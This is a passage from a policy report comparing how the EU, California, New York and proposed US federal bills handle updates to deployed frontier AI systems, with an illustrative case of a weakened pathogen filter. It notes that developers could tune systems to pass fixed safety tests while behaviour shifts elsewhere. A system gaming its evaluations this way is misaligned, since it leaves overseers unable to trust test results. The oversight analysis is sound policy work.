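New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act's requirement for transparency reports closely follows California's and also uses the words "substantially modified".

New York differs in that it is creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to implement the law. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, this office can adopt rules as needed. It could therefore try to specify which updates count as substantial modifications without waiting for the legislature.

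New York's law does not cover companies that only host, license or build on other developers' models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Its reporting duty would therefore not apply to a host that only changed a model's precision or added its own filter.

The table compares the three regimes. New York's penalties are those the governor's office announced in December 2025.

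| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main document | Technical documentation, plus a Model Report from developers that follow the code | Transparency report and, for large developers, a safety framework | Transparency report and, for large developers, a safety framework |
| Change that reopens it | One that materially undermines the safety justification, under the code | A "substantially modified" model | A "substantially modified" model |
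| Official oversight | The AI Office can demand documents and test the model | The attorney general enforces the law; the emergency office receives risk summaries and incident reports | A new state office implements the law and can make rules |
| Approval before release | No | No | No |
| Highest fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

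The fines differ greatly for a large company. For a developer with an annual turnover of $10 billion, 3 per cent would be $300 million, which equals the maximum for 300 violations in California.

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach on the grounds that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument is stronger for rules about safety methods than for rules about identifying the system tested. A rule requiring every report to name the model snapshot, system prompt and filters used in the test would not need rewriting whenever models improved.

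### Voluntary audits and three bills in Congress

Federal oversight is mostly voluntary. Roll Call reported that a June 2026 executive order set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. On 29 September, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk for SpaceX's AI business, signed an accord with President Trump. They agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them and create a board committee to review the findings, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump described the accord as "morally binding".

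The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They will examine controls, which is different from checking that a system card describes the deployed model, though a good audit could do both.

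Congress was considering three stronger proposals as of 4 December 2026, but none was law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Status on 4 December 2026 | Who would evaluate models | Main power over releases |
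|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | New Senate bill from Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Developers would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the House, with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised House bill from Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |

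Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before public release. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, whereas OpenAI described GPT-6 Luna three times in 37 days.

The MONITOR Act comes closest to aircraft certification, since the developer would need permission before release. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. But approval would be useful only for the version the evaluators had seen. If the developer could change the filters the next day without asking again, the approval would soon be out of date, like an old system card. A licensing law therefore needs a rule about updates.

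The July draft of the FRONTIER Act, an earlier version of the bill, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and counted any later "substantial modification" toward that total, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). This would stop a developer from avoiding the law by splitting training into stages. But mentioning modifications in this way only determines which models the law covers, not which updates need a new evaluation.

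### Three triggers for a changed system

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing "material change" with three separate triggers, each with its own consequence:

- **Capability trigger.** The developer must fully re-evaluate the system if its results on a set of benchmarks shift beyond a threshold, if its refusals on a fixed set of safety tests change significantly, or if it gains a dangerous ability.
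- **Drift trigger.** The developer must update its documentation if the system's answers to a large and varied set of prompts change by more than a set amount.
- **Component trigger.** The developer must record and disclose any change to parts such as the system prompt, filters, routing, tools or computing budget, within a fixed period.

Suppose a chatbot has a filter that blocks requests for help with making dangerous pathogens. Biology students complain that it also blocks their homework questions, so the developer makes the filter less strict without changing the model's weights. The thresholds and results in the table are invented because Abraham and Bucknall leave the exact numbers to regulators.

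| Trigger | Test | Threshold | Result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Did the developer change a listed part? | Any change | Yes, the filter | Disclose the change |
| Drift | Share of 10,000 varied prompts whose answers changed noticeably | 1 per cent | 0.2 per cent | None |
| Capability | Share of 2,000 dangerous requests that the system refused or blocked | Change of 3 percentage points | Fell from 96 to 91 per cent | Re-evaluate the system |

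The drift test misses the change because few ordinary prompts concern pathogens. The number of dangerous requests that get through rises from 80 to 180. The component trigger requires disclosure even if the developer has not measured any effect.

The capability trigger works here only if the developer tests the whole deployed system. A model with the same weights has the same abilities, so testing it without the filter would show no meaningful change. Scores that exclude the filters, such as the main disallowed-content scores in OpenAI's August 2026 card, cannot show that a filter has weakened.

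Existing laws would treat the example less clearly. Under the EU's code, the developer would have to update its Model Report if weakening the filter materially undermined the developer's justification. In California, the developer could argue that it had modified only the software around the model, not the model itself. Its position would be weaker if it kept publishing the claim that the filter stopped 96 per cent of such requests, because that could be a misleading statement about how it managed a catastrophic risk.

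Small changes can also add up. If the developer loosened the filter four times and refusals fell by 2 percentage points each time, no single update would reach the 3-point threshold, but the total fall would be 8 points. The developer should therefore compare each update with the last version it fully evaluated, not with the previous week's version.

Developers could also learn to do well on the fixed tests while the system changed in other ways. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, though they don't expect this to fully solve the problem. Their triggers also work best for hosted models, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can alter the model without the developer's knowledge.

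### Audits and revisable safety cases

When a change triggers a new assessment, somebody also has to judge the result. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required annual independent audits of large developers, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. An annual audit could confirm that a company keeps proper records and tests the versions it releases, but it would be a poor way to catch individual updates. DeepSeek made ten releases under one name in nineteen months, or about six a year, so an auditor who examined only the current version once a year would miss most of them.

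A safety case could help connect each update with the evidence it affects. Engineers in other industries use this term for a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. To make the safety case revisable, the developer links every claim to the tests and assumptions behind it, and re-examines the claim when one of them changes.

In the pathogen example, the main claim might be that the chatbot is very unlikely to help a novice make a biological weapon. It could rest on three smaller claims:

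1. The model gives novices little useful help even without a filter.
2. The filter blocks at least 95 per cent of dangerous requests.
3. Staff quickly find and ban people who keep trying.

When the blocked share falls to 91 per cent, the second claim is false. The developer can keep the first claim, because the weights have not changed, but must check whether the third depended on the old filter. If staff found offenders by looking at blocked requests, a weaker filter would also give them fewer warnings. The developer must then either show that the main claim still holds or restore the filter.

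For the MAX, the same method would have linked the 0.6-degree limit to the hazard grade, the simulator trials and the decision to use one sensor. If Boeing raised the limit, it would have had to review all three again together, though it could still have kept its assumption about how pilots would react. A safety case makes a doubtful assumption easier to find, but a reviewer still has to challenge it.

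### Cost, secrecy and independence

Developers can reasonably object that full tests after every update would be slow and expensive. Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to resist their proposal because it would raise costs, subject them to more audits and slow changes to their systems. Separate triggers reduce this burden, since a new system prompt may need only a log entry. It may also make sense to let developers make urgent safety repairs before finishing the paperwork, because a delay could leave users exposed to a known danger.

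Regulators would have more work too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the strength of a check before release is limited by the capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, which would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. If five developers each made one significant update every two weeks, CAISI would have 130 updates a year to review. It could manage only by examining most of them briefly and saving full evaluations for the ones most likely to matter.

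Companies also worry about trade secrets. According to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, NetChoice, which represents technology firms, objected that the audits and data-sharing in a June 2026 draft bill could put trade secrets at risk. This is a good reason to keep some details from the public, but a weaker one to withhold them from an auditor bound to secrecy. An auditor could compare the tested weights and filters with those in use and publish only whether they matched. The public would then have to trust the auditor, as it now has to trust METR's reading of evidence that Anthropic redacted.

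Making the auditor independent of the developer's paperwork is harder. Under the White House accord, companies hire the auditors who assess them. An auditor who reads only the documents the company supplies could approve a system card that accurately reports tests of the wrong version. The FAA had a similar problem when it relied on Boeing to identify the significant changes to the MAX.

Supporters of the July FRONTIER Act wanted a competitive market of verifiers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes this model, argued in a statement published by Capitol Releases that fixed rules cannot keep up with AI, but verifiers could adapt if the government held them accountable for real-world outcomes. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that such a market would take years to set up. The Institute for Security and Technology suggested that government evaluators might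 be faster and more independent than a new private industry, since there are only about five frontier developers.

The SAFE AI Act proposes placing government evaluators inside a company, where they could run their own tests instead of relying on the developer's results. They would still need to know when a system had changed. With access to the company's deployment records, they could see a new filter or model snapshot without waiting for the developer to decide that the change was substantial.
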